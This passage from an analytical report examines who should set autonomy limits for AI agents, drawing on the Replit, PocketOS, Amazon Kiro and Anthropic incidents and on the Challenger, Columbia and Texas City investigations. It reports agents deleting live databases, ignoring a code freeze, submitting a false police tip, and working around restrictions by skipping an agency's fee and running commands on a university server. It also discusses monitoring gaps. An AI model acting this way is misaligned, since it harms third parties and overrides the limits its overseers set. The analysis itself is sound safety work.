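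Railway's account is slightly different. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, Abdelwahab writes that customers could already create tokens for a single workspace or project. The token in this incident covered the whole account, the widest access Railway offers. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work needed.

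The two sides therefore disagree about how much choice PocketOS had. They agree that the token was far too broad, and neither suggests that anyone had decided to let a coding agent delete the live database. Crane had written safety rules into the project's configuration, and he told readers that his setup was what the vendors recommend. But like Lemkin's freeze, those rules were instructions to a model, and they did not limit what the token allowed.

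Outside commentators put more of the responsibility on PocketOS. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes the company as using the agent on live infrastructure when it should have kept the agent in a test environment. Crane says the agent was working in the test environment. Both descriptions are partly true, because a test environment does not confine an agent that can obtain a key to everything else.

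PocketOS's customers, the rental companies, bore part of the loss. They lost reservation records and new customer sign-ups, and the outage lasted about 30 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that Crane spent hours helping them reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The most recent full backup he could restore was three months old. The rental companies had no say in what PocketOS's coding agent could access and probably did not know it used one.

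Railway recovered the data by April 27, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported. Customers who deleted something through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but requests sent directly by other software, as the agent's was, took effect immediately. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to those requests and to the backups, and promised to clarify what each token permits.

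Crane could not have made that change himself. Under Calabresi and Melamed's principle that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, Railway should bear at least part of this one. A single delay at Railway protects every customer, while without it each customer has to check every token it has ever created. PocketOS could also have cut its losses cheaply by keeping a recent backup somewhere else. A company that carefully decides who may set its agents' thresholds can still inherit a much wider threshold from a supplier. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about changes of their own.

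### Amazon: a role wider than anyone expected

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times and Amazon have given competing explanations.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's account, which relies on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without intervening. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, causing a 13-hour interruption. According to the newspaper, Amazon treated such tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The newspaper also reported that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

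Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said a role (the set of permissions attached to a user) had been set up incorrectly, and that the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon had told the Financial Times that the engineer's permissions were broader than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. It also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

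The Financial Times reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, and a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event happened in a different part of the company.

Whether the cause was "AI" or "user error" matters to Amazon, which sells Kiro to its cloud customers, but it has less bearing on who should set thresholds. If Amazon is right, an engineer had permissions that nobody intended, and the engineer's agent could use them. The misconfigured role would then have set the agent's autonomy threshold without anyone choosing it. If the Financial Times is also right that agents routinely received their users' permissions, every mistake in a person's permissions would also apply to their agent.

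Both accounts omit how the deletion went ahead when Kiro, by default, asks before acting. Either the engineer approved it, perhaps without reading the request closely, or someone had changed the default. If engineers approve requests by habit, they need fewer requests or better information about each one. If someone had removed the approval step, the question is who, and the remedy is a setting that individual engineers cannot change.

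Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and added staff training. A second check is a reasonable response to user error, so The Decoder seems to go too far in arguing that introducing these measures after the event "sits uneasily" with blaming the user. The rule at least stops one engineer from deciding alone, but the reviewer is a colleague who may not bear the loss. Amazon's customers in the region went without the service, and its engineers had to restore it. By Amazon's account, no customer inquired about the interruption, so the loss to outsiders was probably small.

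A separate dispute in March 2026 concerned Amazon's retail business. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried a Financial Times report about a meeting of engineers. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed AI-assisted changes as one of their characteristics. According to the note, one contributing factor was new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

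Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It said the meeting reviewed separate outages from a single week, only one of which involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. None of the outages involved AI-written code or AWS, and the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

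The briefing note and Amazon's reply may cover different sets of incidents, since the note spans months and the reply spans a week. Because Amazon denies the sign-off rule, the episode is poor evidence that companies respond to failures by moving approval to senior staff. An autonomy threshold would not have prevented the one incident that Amazon describes, because a person made the change after following bad advice. Amazon accepted that its systems had let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

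### Anthropic: people outside the company

In the Replit and PocketOS cases, the person who used the agent at least shared the loss. On July 18, 2026, an agent that Anthropic was testing submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police, who had nothing to do with the test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips about the homicide. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form without a name.

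Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, making purchases, entering personal data and making any destructive submission, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The people who wrote this list presumably never considered a police tip form. A list of forbidden actions permits everything else, including actions nobody thought of. Denying actions by default, as AWS's Cedar does, might have blocked the tip, but it would also have made a test on random websites much harder to run.

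The police website marked the tip as spam and did not forward it to investigators, and no one noticed for more than two months. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that the police say Anthropic told them on October 7, while Anthropic says it was October 8.

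People who monitor agents tend to look for the failures they already expect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which came out before the October disclosure, described monitors that searched records of recent tests for models breaking out of their test environments. Those searches covered models that Anthropic had not yet released. The tip may have fallen outside the search both because Haiku 4.5 was already on sale and because it did not need to break out of anything to reach a public website.

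The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable" and said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or given a family false hope. Neither the police nor the families knew about the test, so they could not have agreed or objected to its limits. They learned of the tip only because Anthropic told them.

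Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases involving outside organizations, including government agencies. In one, during a researcher's statistics project, Claude obtained data from a state agency without paying the agency's fee. In others, it ran commands on a university's server and submitted a sensitive form on another real website. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and that it notified every agency involved.

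In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task. Anthropic thinks the police tip was different and that the model was probably just producing example content. If so, better obedience would not have helped much, because the tip did not clearly break any of the model's rules.

Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It is also moving internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure. That move could affect who decides, since a team setting up a test would have to work within limits that a central group maintains. Anthropic made both decisions itself. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent third-party verification.

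### Incident reports as evidence

The four public cases are a tiny sample of agent incidents, since the technology executives in IBM's survey reported an average of 54 per organization in a year. They are also an unusual sample, partly because of how they became public. Lemkin and Crane posted complaints that spread widely, Amazon employees spoke to a newspaper, and Anthropic chose to publish. A database that disappears in nine seconds makes a better story than a refund agent that wrongly refuses three claims a day, even if the refund agent costs customers more over a year.

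Even a complete list of failures would not show which decision-maker is safest. If sponsors set the thresholds at 900 companies and risk-bearers at 100, and 1% of each group had a serious failure, sponsors would account for nine of the ten failures even though the two arrangements were equally safe. To compare them, a researcher would need to know how many companies use each arrangement and how much their agents do.

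Incident reports leave out the savings companies miss when a limit is too low, so someone who learned about thresholds only from incidents would conclude that every limit should be lower.

The people who write these accounts have a stake in how the incidents look. Crane needed to explain the failure to his customers, and he blamed two vendors. Railway used its account to recommend several of its own products as safer ways to use agents. Amazon said in its February statement that the outage was in one of its 39 regions worldwide, but in a statement to The Decoder it described the same location as one of its two regions in mainland China. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first makes the outage sound smaller.

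The best-supported finding from these cases is that authority was wider than intended. Four admissions concern this problem, and they deserve more weight because they hurt those who made them. Railway conceded that customers could easily create a token that was too powerful, Amazon that a role was misconfigured, and Anthropic that its instructions had left out forms. Masad conceded that Replit should have made the deletion impossible.

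The agents' own explanations are much weaker evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's agent, when questioned, generated text admitting it had panicked and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. Crane's agent generated a similar list of the rules it had broken. A language model can produce a plausible confession whether or not it reflects what caused the action. The one claim Lemkin could check, about whether he could get his data back, was wrong.

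Incident databases do not identify who granted an agent its authority. The AI Incident Database collects press reports and links organizations to incidents by role. Its *SaaStr* page, for example, lists the company as a harmed party. But its pages on the Kiro and PocketOS cases show no field for the person who approved the agent's permissions, so a researcher could not use the database to test whether limits set by sponsors fail more often than others.

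The databases can also preserve early or disputed versions of events. The AI Incident Database's page on Kiro reproduces a blog post, *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), which presents the Financial Times version as fact and includes the second AWS incident, which Amazon denies. In the OECD's incident monitor, the AI-generated summary for *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) refers to "significant data loss". The entry is dated April 27, the day Crane announced the recovery.

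Companies' internal reviews could be more useful. Amazon says it examines incidents through a process called Correction of Error whether or not customers noticed them, so the cases are not selected by publicity. Reviewers could identify who assigned the role and when someone last checked it. But Amazon has not published its review of the Cost Explorer outage, and no outside body has investigated these four cases the way official boards have investigated spacecraft and refinery accidents.

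### The four answers compared

In all four cases, whoever authorized the agent seems not to have known how much it could do. Lemkin and Crane both had a lot to lose, and that did not protect them, which complicates the argument about incentives. Giving the rental companies a veto over the agent's limits would not have helped either, because they would have approved the limit in Crane's safety rules, not the one in the token. A consent rule works only if someone first tests what the agent can reach and shows the result to the people asked to agree.

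The cases also support giving the people who bear the risk some role in setting thresholds, though that role would vary between cases. The police would certainly have refused to let an AI system send them invented evidence, and they needed no technical knowledge to do so. Asking the owner of every web page for consent is impractical, but someone at Anthropic whose job was to represent outsiders might have asked what would happen if the model reached a form that real people rely on.

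The companies that changed the limits after an incident mostly added delay, separation or a second person. None is known to have let the people who bore the loss help set the new limits.

| Case | Who granted the authority | Whether anyone knew its extent | Who bore the loss | Who changed the limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Lemkin set the task; Replit's product gave the agent access to the live database | Lemkin apparently did not; he relied on an instruction to freeze the code | Lemkin, mostly in time, since Replit recovered the data | Replit, by separating test and live databases |
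| Amazon, December 2025 | An engineer let Kiro make changes; who assigned the engineer's role is not public | Amazon says the permissions were broader than expected | Cost Explorer customers in one region, and the staff who restored the service | Amazon, by requiring peer review for access to live systems |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Crane ran the agent; the authority came from a token created for another purpose | Apparently not; Railway accepts that the token's scope was not obvious | PocketOS and its car-rental customers | Railway, by delaying all deletions for 48 hours |
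| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic staff who set up the test; their names are not public | The instructions overlooked forms, and Anthropic found the tip 72 days later | Philadelphia police, though the site marked the tip as spam | Anthropic, by cutting live internet access for internal evaluations |

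## Accident investigations and safety-culture research

Official boards investigated the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, which each killed a crew of seven, and an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery that killed 15 workers. These disasters are much better documented than AI agent incidents because the boards had access to witnesses and internal messages. The investigations bear on autonomy thresholds because in each case managers with a schedule or a budget to meet accepted risks that killed other people.

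Accident investigations often conclude that someone independent of schedule and budget should have the power to refuse. They give good reasons for this, but they are weaker evidence that it prevents accidents.

### Challenger: a veto that its holder gave up

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the project.

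After finding serious O-ring damage on a 1985 shuttle flight, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal reason not to launch. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The top two shuttle program officials and the launch director did not know it existed. The constraint therefore depended on a manager who was also responsible for having the boosters ready on schedule.

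The evening before the launch, the forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would harden the O-rings and slow their sealing. On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that such a rule might delay the launch until April.

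Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto. Its managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation. The commission concluded that they did this at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

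Consent rules give risk-bearers a similar right to refuse, and they could fail in the same way. A support manager at the retailer who depends on the head of customer operations for a budget or a promotion may agree to a refund limit for the same reason Thiokol agreed to the launch.

Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening its staff felt they had to prove that it was not, and they couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that no one could have proved that the cold would make all the joints fail, because five of the six similar joints on Challenger's boosters held.

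The crew had no part in the decision. General Donald Kutyna, another commission member, told Mulloy that if he had argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. NASA's rules now require the consent of the people taking such a risk. Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level and did not tell the shuttle program's director, although they spoke that night about the weather where ships would recover the boosters. The launch director said later that he would not have launched if he had known.

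Schedule pressure had been building for years. NASA flew nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and had projected 24 a year by 1990. The commission doubted that NASA could have flown even the 15. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reproduces the commission's recommendation on flight rates, which refers to "relentless pressure" to fly more often.

### Columbia: a safety office paid by the program it checked

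Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. This strike damaged the wing's heat protection, and the shuttle broke up during its return on February 1.

Engineers assessing the foam strike on the space shuttle Columbia wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but program managers turned them down. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) described this as an inverted burden of proof, because the engineers had to show that the damage was dangerous without the pictures that could have shown it. They relied on a computer model designed for much smaller debris and tested with pieces about 1/400 the size of the foam. Their briefing to the mission's engineering staff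 took 40 minutes, but the managers in charge of the mission spent only about three minutes on it.

Those managers were also under schedule pressure. NASA had committed to launching a major part of the International Space Station on February 19, 2004, and by December 2002 the schedule had no slack left. Linda Ham, who chaired Columbia's mission management team, was also preparing the next shuttle launch, and most of her questions about the foam concerned that launch rather than the crew in orbit.

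NASA was supposed to have fixed its safety oversight after Challenger. The Presidential Commission on the accident had noticed that no witness mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony. Nobody had invited the safety staff to the conference call with Thiokol. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20, of whom one spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's maintenance, reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware.

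In response, NASA set up a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. NASA also moved the quality staff at two centers out of the engineering organizations, and expected its safety workforce to grow by about 24% in 1987 and 35% in 1988. On an organization chart, this arrangement would look like an independent risk function.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found, however, that the shuttle program still "bought" safety services from NASA's centers, so it paid the people who were supposed to check it. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four overlapping safety roles and had to assess his own work independently. Safety staff also lacked the means to do detailed analysis, so they could either accept the program's conclusions or argue in meetings with people who almost always had more information. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they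 had some formal authority but very little real authority.

The board recommended creating a Technical Engineering Authority. Under the recommendation, as reproduced by Spaceflight Now, only this body could waive technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and get its money directly from headquarters. It would have no responsibility for schedule or program cost, according to a second Spaceflight Now report. Board member Stephen Turcotte told FlightGlobal that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

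The board took much of this design from the US Navy. The fleet runs its nuclear reactors from day to day, but within limits set by an independent part of the Naval Reactors program. The engineers in charge of these requirements aren't responsible for cost or schedule. If the operators wrote the requirements and a safety office then reviewed them, the reviewers would always start from what the operators had written.

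### Texas City: cuts from the center, discretion at the site

On March 23, 2005, operators at the Texas City refinery overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid and vapor escaped through a drum that vented straight into the air, and the vapor exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). When it released the findings, the Board noted that all of those killed were in or near work trailers, some only 121 feet from the drum. They were contractors with no part in the restart, and nobody had warned them about it.

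BP did not accept this risk in a single meeting. CBS News reported that BP ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending across its refineries soon after it acquired this one through its merger with Amoco. Process Engineering's *Cost cutting BP bosses blamed for Texas City disaster* (2007) reports the board's finding that executives made major cuts without assessing the effect on safety at the site. They ordered the cuts from far away, and the people who worked near the drum and the trailers had no say in the budget.

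Unlike the senior officials at NASA in 1986, BP had warnings from its own audits and internal investigations, which had already identified many of the problems, according to *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007). BP said it disagreed with parts of the CSB's report but did not specify which. Detecting a hazard evidently does little good if the people who detect it cannot make anyone spend money to fix it.

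At the US Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP also appointed an independent panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine its five US refineries. The Baker Panel reported in January 2007 that BP had given refinery managers a lot of discretion without clearly defining what it expected of them in preventing fires and explosions. BP had also judged safety by injury rates, which mostly reflect falls and similar accidents and so can improve while the risk of an explosion grows. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, her response to the panel, Merritt held BP's top leadership accountable.

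Texas City complicates the argument for delegating decisions to people with local knowledge. The refinery's managers knew the equipment much better than executives in London did, and BP had delegated responsibility for safety to them, but they also had to meet the budget those executives set.

### How people come to accept more risk

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found that engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules, even though the launch can look like a gamble by managers who put the schedule first. When an O-ring came back damaged, they investigated, decided that the damage was tolerable and recorded it as an acceptable risk. Similar damage on the next flight then looked normal, and slightly worse damage looked like a small step. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

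The figures fit her account. The Presidential Commission found one O-ring problem in the main booster joints during the first nine flights, then problems on more than half of the next sixteen. Marshall's head of quality said later that the data "just jumps off the page", but nobody had assembled it. Another chapter of the commission's report describes a similar sequence, in which managers did not recognize the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

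Even Boisjoly had been willing to keep flying in normal conditions. He told the commission that he had accepted the earlier flights because tests had shown the O-rings staying in contact with the metal during the first fraction of a second after ignition. So an engineer prepared to confront his managers had accepted much of the same risk they had. Better incentives for those managers might have changed the decision on the night before the launch, but probably not the years of small decisions before it.

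Vaughan also described structural secrecy, in which specialization and layers of reporting keep people from seeing the whole problem even when nobody is hiding anything. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the commission's explanation, poor communication and management at Marshall, has dominated discussion of the accident. The two explanations overlap but suggest different remedies. NASA could replace managers who withheld information, but if the organization's structure kept people from understanding that information, their replacements would struggle to understand it too.

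Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, offered a more general model in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organization's daily work as a point inside three boundaries, beyond which the organization runs out of money, the staff have more work than they can do, or accidents happen. Managers push work away from the financial boundary and staff push it away from the workload boundary, so it drifts toward the accident boundary. This can happen without anyone choosing it, and each person may see only a small part of the drift.

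Rasmussen drew on studies of real accidents, including ferry disasters, but his model is hard to test because nobody can measure the distance to the last boundary before an accident. Its practical value is in the remedy he proposed, which was to make the boundary visible and teach people to work safely near it. He preferred this to campaigns for extra caution, which he thought the same pressures would soon undo.

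Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) examines organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents, drawing on research aboard aircraft carriers, in nuclear power plants and elsewhere. One habit the book describes is deference to expertise. In an emergency, decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank, and return to the usual hierarchy afterwards. On a carrier, for example, a junior sailor who sees something on the deck can stop a landing.

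Such a rule is much easier to state than to follow. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. But the board found that engineers' worried e-mails about the foam never reached the managers who could act on them, and that people in meetings felt pressure not to speak about matters outside their specialty. Deference to expertise also doesn't settle who the expert is when specialists disagree. Mulloy had technical arguments too, including tests in which O-rings sealed at 30°F, though the tests did not use an actual booster joint.

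Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, put more emphasis on organizational structure. In *Failure to Learn* (2008), his book on Texas City, he argued that safety specialists lose influence when they report to the manager whose production they might interrupt. He wanted them to report through a separate line to someone senior at headquarters. He also criticized bonuses that heavily rewarded cost control and production and measured safety mainly by injury rates. A refinery manager could earn the safety part of the bonus by preventing falls and still put off replacing a dangerous drum. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this problem when a company rewards only what it can easily measure.

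Hopkins's argument suggests that the compliance officer who reviews the retailer's refund agent should report to the chief risk officer rather than the head of customer operations. NASA's experience suggests that the officer's budget should also come from outside customer operations.

### What surveys of safety climate add

*The US Chemical Safety Board*, a 2019 blog post, quotes the board's finding that Texas City had "organizational causes embedded in the refinery's culture". Such explanations are difficult to test. In *NASA Cultures*, part of a NASA history volume, the political scientist Todd La Porte calls organizational culture a "slippery concept", although all three contributors find it useful.

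Researchers have tried to measure safety culture by asking employees how seriously their organization takes safety. They call the shared answer the organization's safety climate. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), a meta-analysis by Beus, Payne and colleagues, found that organizations with a better safety climate had fewer injuries afterwards. The correlation was about −0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in injuries.

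The correlation was slightly stronger, at about −0.29, when researchers measured injuries first and climate later. Part of the link may therefore exist because people who have seen colleagues get hurt think worse of their employer's attitude to safety. Some surveys also asked about accidents directly, which inflated the correlation.

The meta-analysis supports the modest claim that positive attitudes to safety are associated with fewer injuries. It covers everyday injuries far more than explosions, and Texas City shows how different the two can be. It also doesn't compare companies whose safety staff can stop work with those whose safety staff can only advise, so it can't show who should have that authority.

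### Does independent authority prevent accidents?

An investigator who knows how the flight ended can trace the O-ring problem back and see warnings at every stage, but managers at the time had to pick it out from thousands of other problems. By 2003, NASA's list of critical items had 5,396 entries. The failure of any of 4,222 of these items could have destroyed a shuttle or killed its crew, either alone or if a backup also failed, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of those 4,222. An independent authority could not have refused every waiver without grounding the shuttle, and if it had granted most of them, it might well have granted the fatal one too.

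Some people warned of the problems beforehand, so hindsight does not explain everything. Thiokol's engineers objected the night before the Challenger launch. Government auditors concluded in 1990 that NASA lacked an independent and effective safety organization, and a review team repeated the criticism after several close calls in the late 1990s. In 2002, the year before the Columbia accident, a task force proposed a kind of consent rule in which a launch would need "three keys", one held by an independent safety function and the others by NASA and its main contractor. But nobody has counted how many similar warnings were made about programs that never had a disaster.

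Accident boards rarely check how common schedule pressure and weak safety offices are in organizations without accidents, and AI incident reports share this weakness. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board tried to correct it by studying three successful programs. One, the Navy's nuclear program, had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. In another, the Air Force used the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation, which had no schedule or cost to protect, to verify its rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones.

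However, the board chose these programs because they were successful, and they differed from NASA in many ways besides who held authority. The failure rates are also weak evidence, because they mostly reflect differences between the vehicles. NASA had a weak safety office but lost only two shuttles in 113 flights, or about 1.8%, which is lower than the Air Force figure the board presented as a good example. Shuttles carried people, and NASA built and checked them accordingly.

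After the Columbia accident, NASA gave engineers outside the shuttle program more authority, and the shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew. This is encouraging, but NASA would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing those flights safely even if the risk had stayed at two losses in 113 flights. NASA also changed the fuel tank and started inspecting the heat protection in orbit. Because such disasters are rare, investigators have very little data to separate the effects of these changes.

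Charles Perrow was skeptical for a different reason. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies are so complex and tightly connected that small failures will eventually combine in ways nobody can foresee or stop in time. Changing how the operating organization is structured would not remove this danger, and an extra safeguard can make it worse because it is another part that can fail. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board accepted part of his argument and warned that more protective layers are not always better.

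Perrow's argument is less convincing for these three disasters. People had seen damaged O-rings, foam strikes and the dangerous drum many times, and none of these hazards needed an unforeseeable combination of failures to cause harm. Perrow did not regard Challenger as a normal accident in his sense. His theory may describe a real limit on what independent authority can achieve, but these organizations failed well before reaching that limit.

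A stronger objection to independent authority is that NASA had safety offices before both accidents, and they prevented neither. Defenders reply that those offices were not truly independent, since the programs funded or supervised them. The history supports this reply, but if every safety office that fails is judged not to have been independent enough, no failure can count as evidence against independent authority.

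Researchers can avoid this problem by defining independence before an accident. The Columbia board set fairly precise conditions for the authority it proposed, so researchers could compare companies that meet them with companies that don't, though the comparison would need many companies or many years.

Independent authority also does not guarantee good judgment. BP made large safety reforms after Texas City, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) linked that accident to a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo. The investigations give good reason why people responsible for a schedule should not be the only ones who can waive a safety limit. They are less clear about how many accidents a separate authority would prevent, and they provide little evidence about projects it might stop for no good reason.

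### What applies to software agents

The O-ring waivers have a close equivalent in software. Suppose the refund agent's limit is $500 and the head of customer operations can grant exceptions during busy periods. After six exceptions at $800 without trouble, the higher figure will feel like the normal limit, and the next request will be for $1,000. The retailer could send each request to someone outside customer operations and set an expiry date for any exception granted. It could also decide in advance what result would lower the limit, because people tend to reinterpret bad results once they are used to them.

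A run of good results is weak evidence of safety when losses are rare. NASA mistakenly treated each safe return of a damaged shuttle as proof that the damage was harmless. If an agent might be able to delete every customer record, its sponsor should have to show that it can't or that the company could recover, not just that a year has passed without a deletion.

For ordinary refunds, though, a retailer can learn much faster than NASA could. Challenger was lost on the twenty-fifth shuttle flight, while a refund agent may handle more than 25 claims in an hour. Staff can audit a sample, measure the error rate and try a new limit on a small share of cases. They can lower the limit in seconds, recover some wrongful payments and pay customers whose valid claims the agent refused. The retailer therefore has less need for an independent engineer to approve every change, and waiting for approval would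 cost more than it saved.

Speed also makes it easier to remove a safeguard. NASA's managers had to hold meetings and sign documents to fly with a known problem, which left a record for investigators, but a manager can raise an agent's limit from a settings page without telling anyone. Some software failures also leave no time to react, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, which is the kind of tightly coupled failure Perrow described.

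The people at risk are also much harder to consult. NASA knew who its astronauts were, and BP could have spoken to the people in the trailers. A retailer's customers are scattered, most don't know that an agent is judging their claims, and those wrongly refused may assume the decision is correct. Weick and Sutcliffe's approach relies on somebody close to the danger noticing it and speaking up. The employee closest to a refund agent's decision may see only a closed case, so someone has to actively look for mistakes.

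The Navy's division of authority may be the most useful model for a retailer, since it doesn't require an outsider to approve each decision. An independent team could set outer limits, such as a maximum for each refund, a daily total and a ban on closing accounts. The team would need independent funding and a strict process for waiving those limits. Customer operations could adjust the agent freely within them, changing the everyday refund limit as often as the error data justified.

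## Arrangements in other fields that give risk-bearers the decision

The Navy's reactor program keeps the people who run the reactors from setting their own limits. Some other fields also give power to the people who would suffer or pay if something went wrong. These risk-bearers can often withhold consent, stop the work, or refuse a request to raise a limit, but they rarely set the limit alone.

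There is little evidence of how well such arrangements work, because organizations that adopt them seldom compare their results with those of similar organizations that don't. But the rules are public and detailed, and investigators have examined some of the failures closely.

### NASA: consent on behalf of the crew

NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), in effect until April 2027, requires a named manager to accept the risk when a project goes ahead despite a known danger. A committee cannot accept it, so one person is always accountable.

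The manager also needs the agreement of a Technical Authority, a specialist in engineering, safety or health whose power comes from the head of the agency. The specialist must agree that the technical case is sound, that the manager has the authority to accept the risk, and that the risk is acceptable. If the specialist disagrees, the decision goes up a level. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, a dispute can rise as far as the agency's Administrator, and these specialists get their funding from outside the project. Even when everyone agrees, the manager reports the decision one level up so that someone can track the total risk.

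If people could be hurt, the official spokesperson for the astronauts or pilots must also formally consent on their behalf, and so must their supervisory chain. The Administrator gives consent for risks to the general public.

This is a consent rule that works through representatives, which makes it practical but weaker. An astronaut's supervisor understands the danger well but may want the mission to fly. The Administrator's consent for the public is weaker still, because the public cannot refuse and the Administrator runs the agency that wants to fly.

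NASA also treats waiving a safety requirement, relaxing one or canceling a planned test as accepting risk, even if nobody describes it that way, so each needs the same agreement. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* says the organizations that agreed to a requirement must also agree to waive it, unless the agency has formally delegated that power. Under these rules, a booster manager should not be able to waive a launch constraint six times without outside agreement, as Mulloy did before Challenger. Managers must also record the assumptions behind each decision and review them at set intervals.

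When a NASA unit takes delivery of a system, it becomes responsible for any risks the supplier accepted, and its own specialists must evaluate those risks. A company could likewise have someone review and accept an AI agent's default threshold before switching the agent on.

The full process takes time, so NASA exempts minor risks from it. Managers of cheaper, less important missions can leave most formal decisions until major reviews, unless staff or the public could be hurt. NASA has flown too few crewed missions for anyone to measure whether the consent rule prevents accidents.

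### The US military: higher risks go to higher officials

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* sends larger risks to more senior officials. Engineers rate each hazard by how bad an accident would be and how likely it is. A hazard that could kill someone or cost at least $10 million is "catastrophic". The risk from such a hazard is "serious" if an accident is unlikely but possible during the life of the system, and "high" if one is likely to happen at some point.

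The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) specifies who can accept each level of risk. The program manager, who is responsible for delivering the system, can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to a program executive officer, and high risks go to the head of acquisition for the military service.

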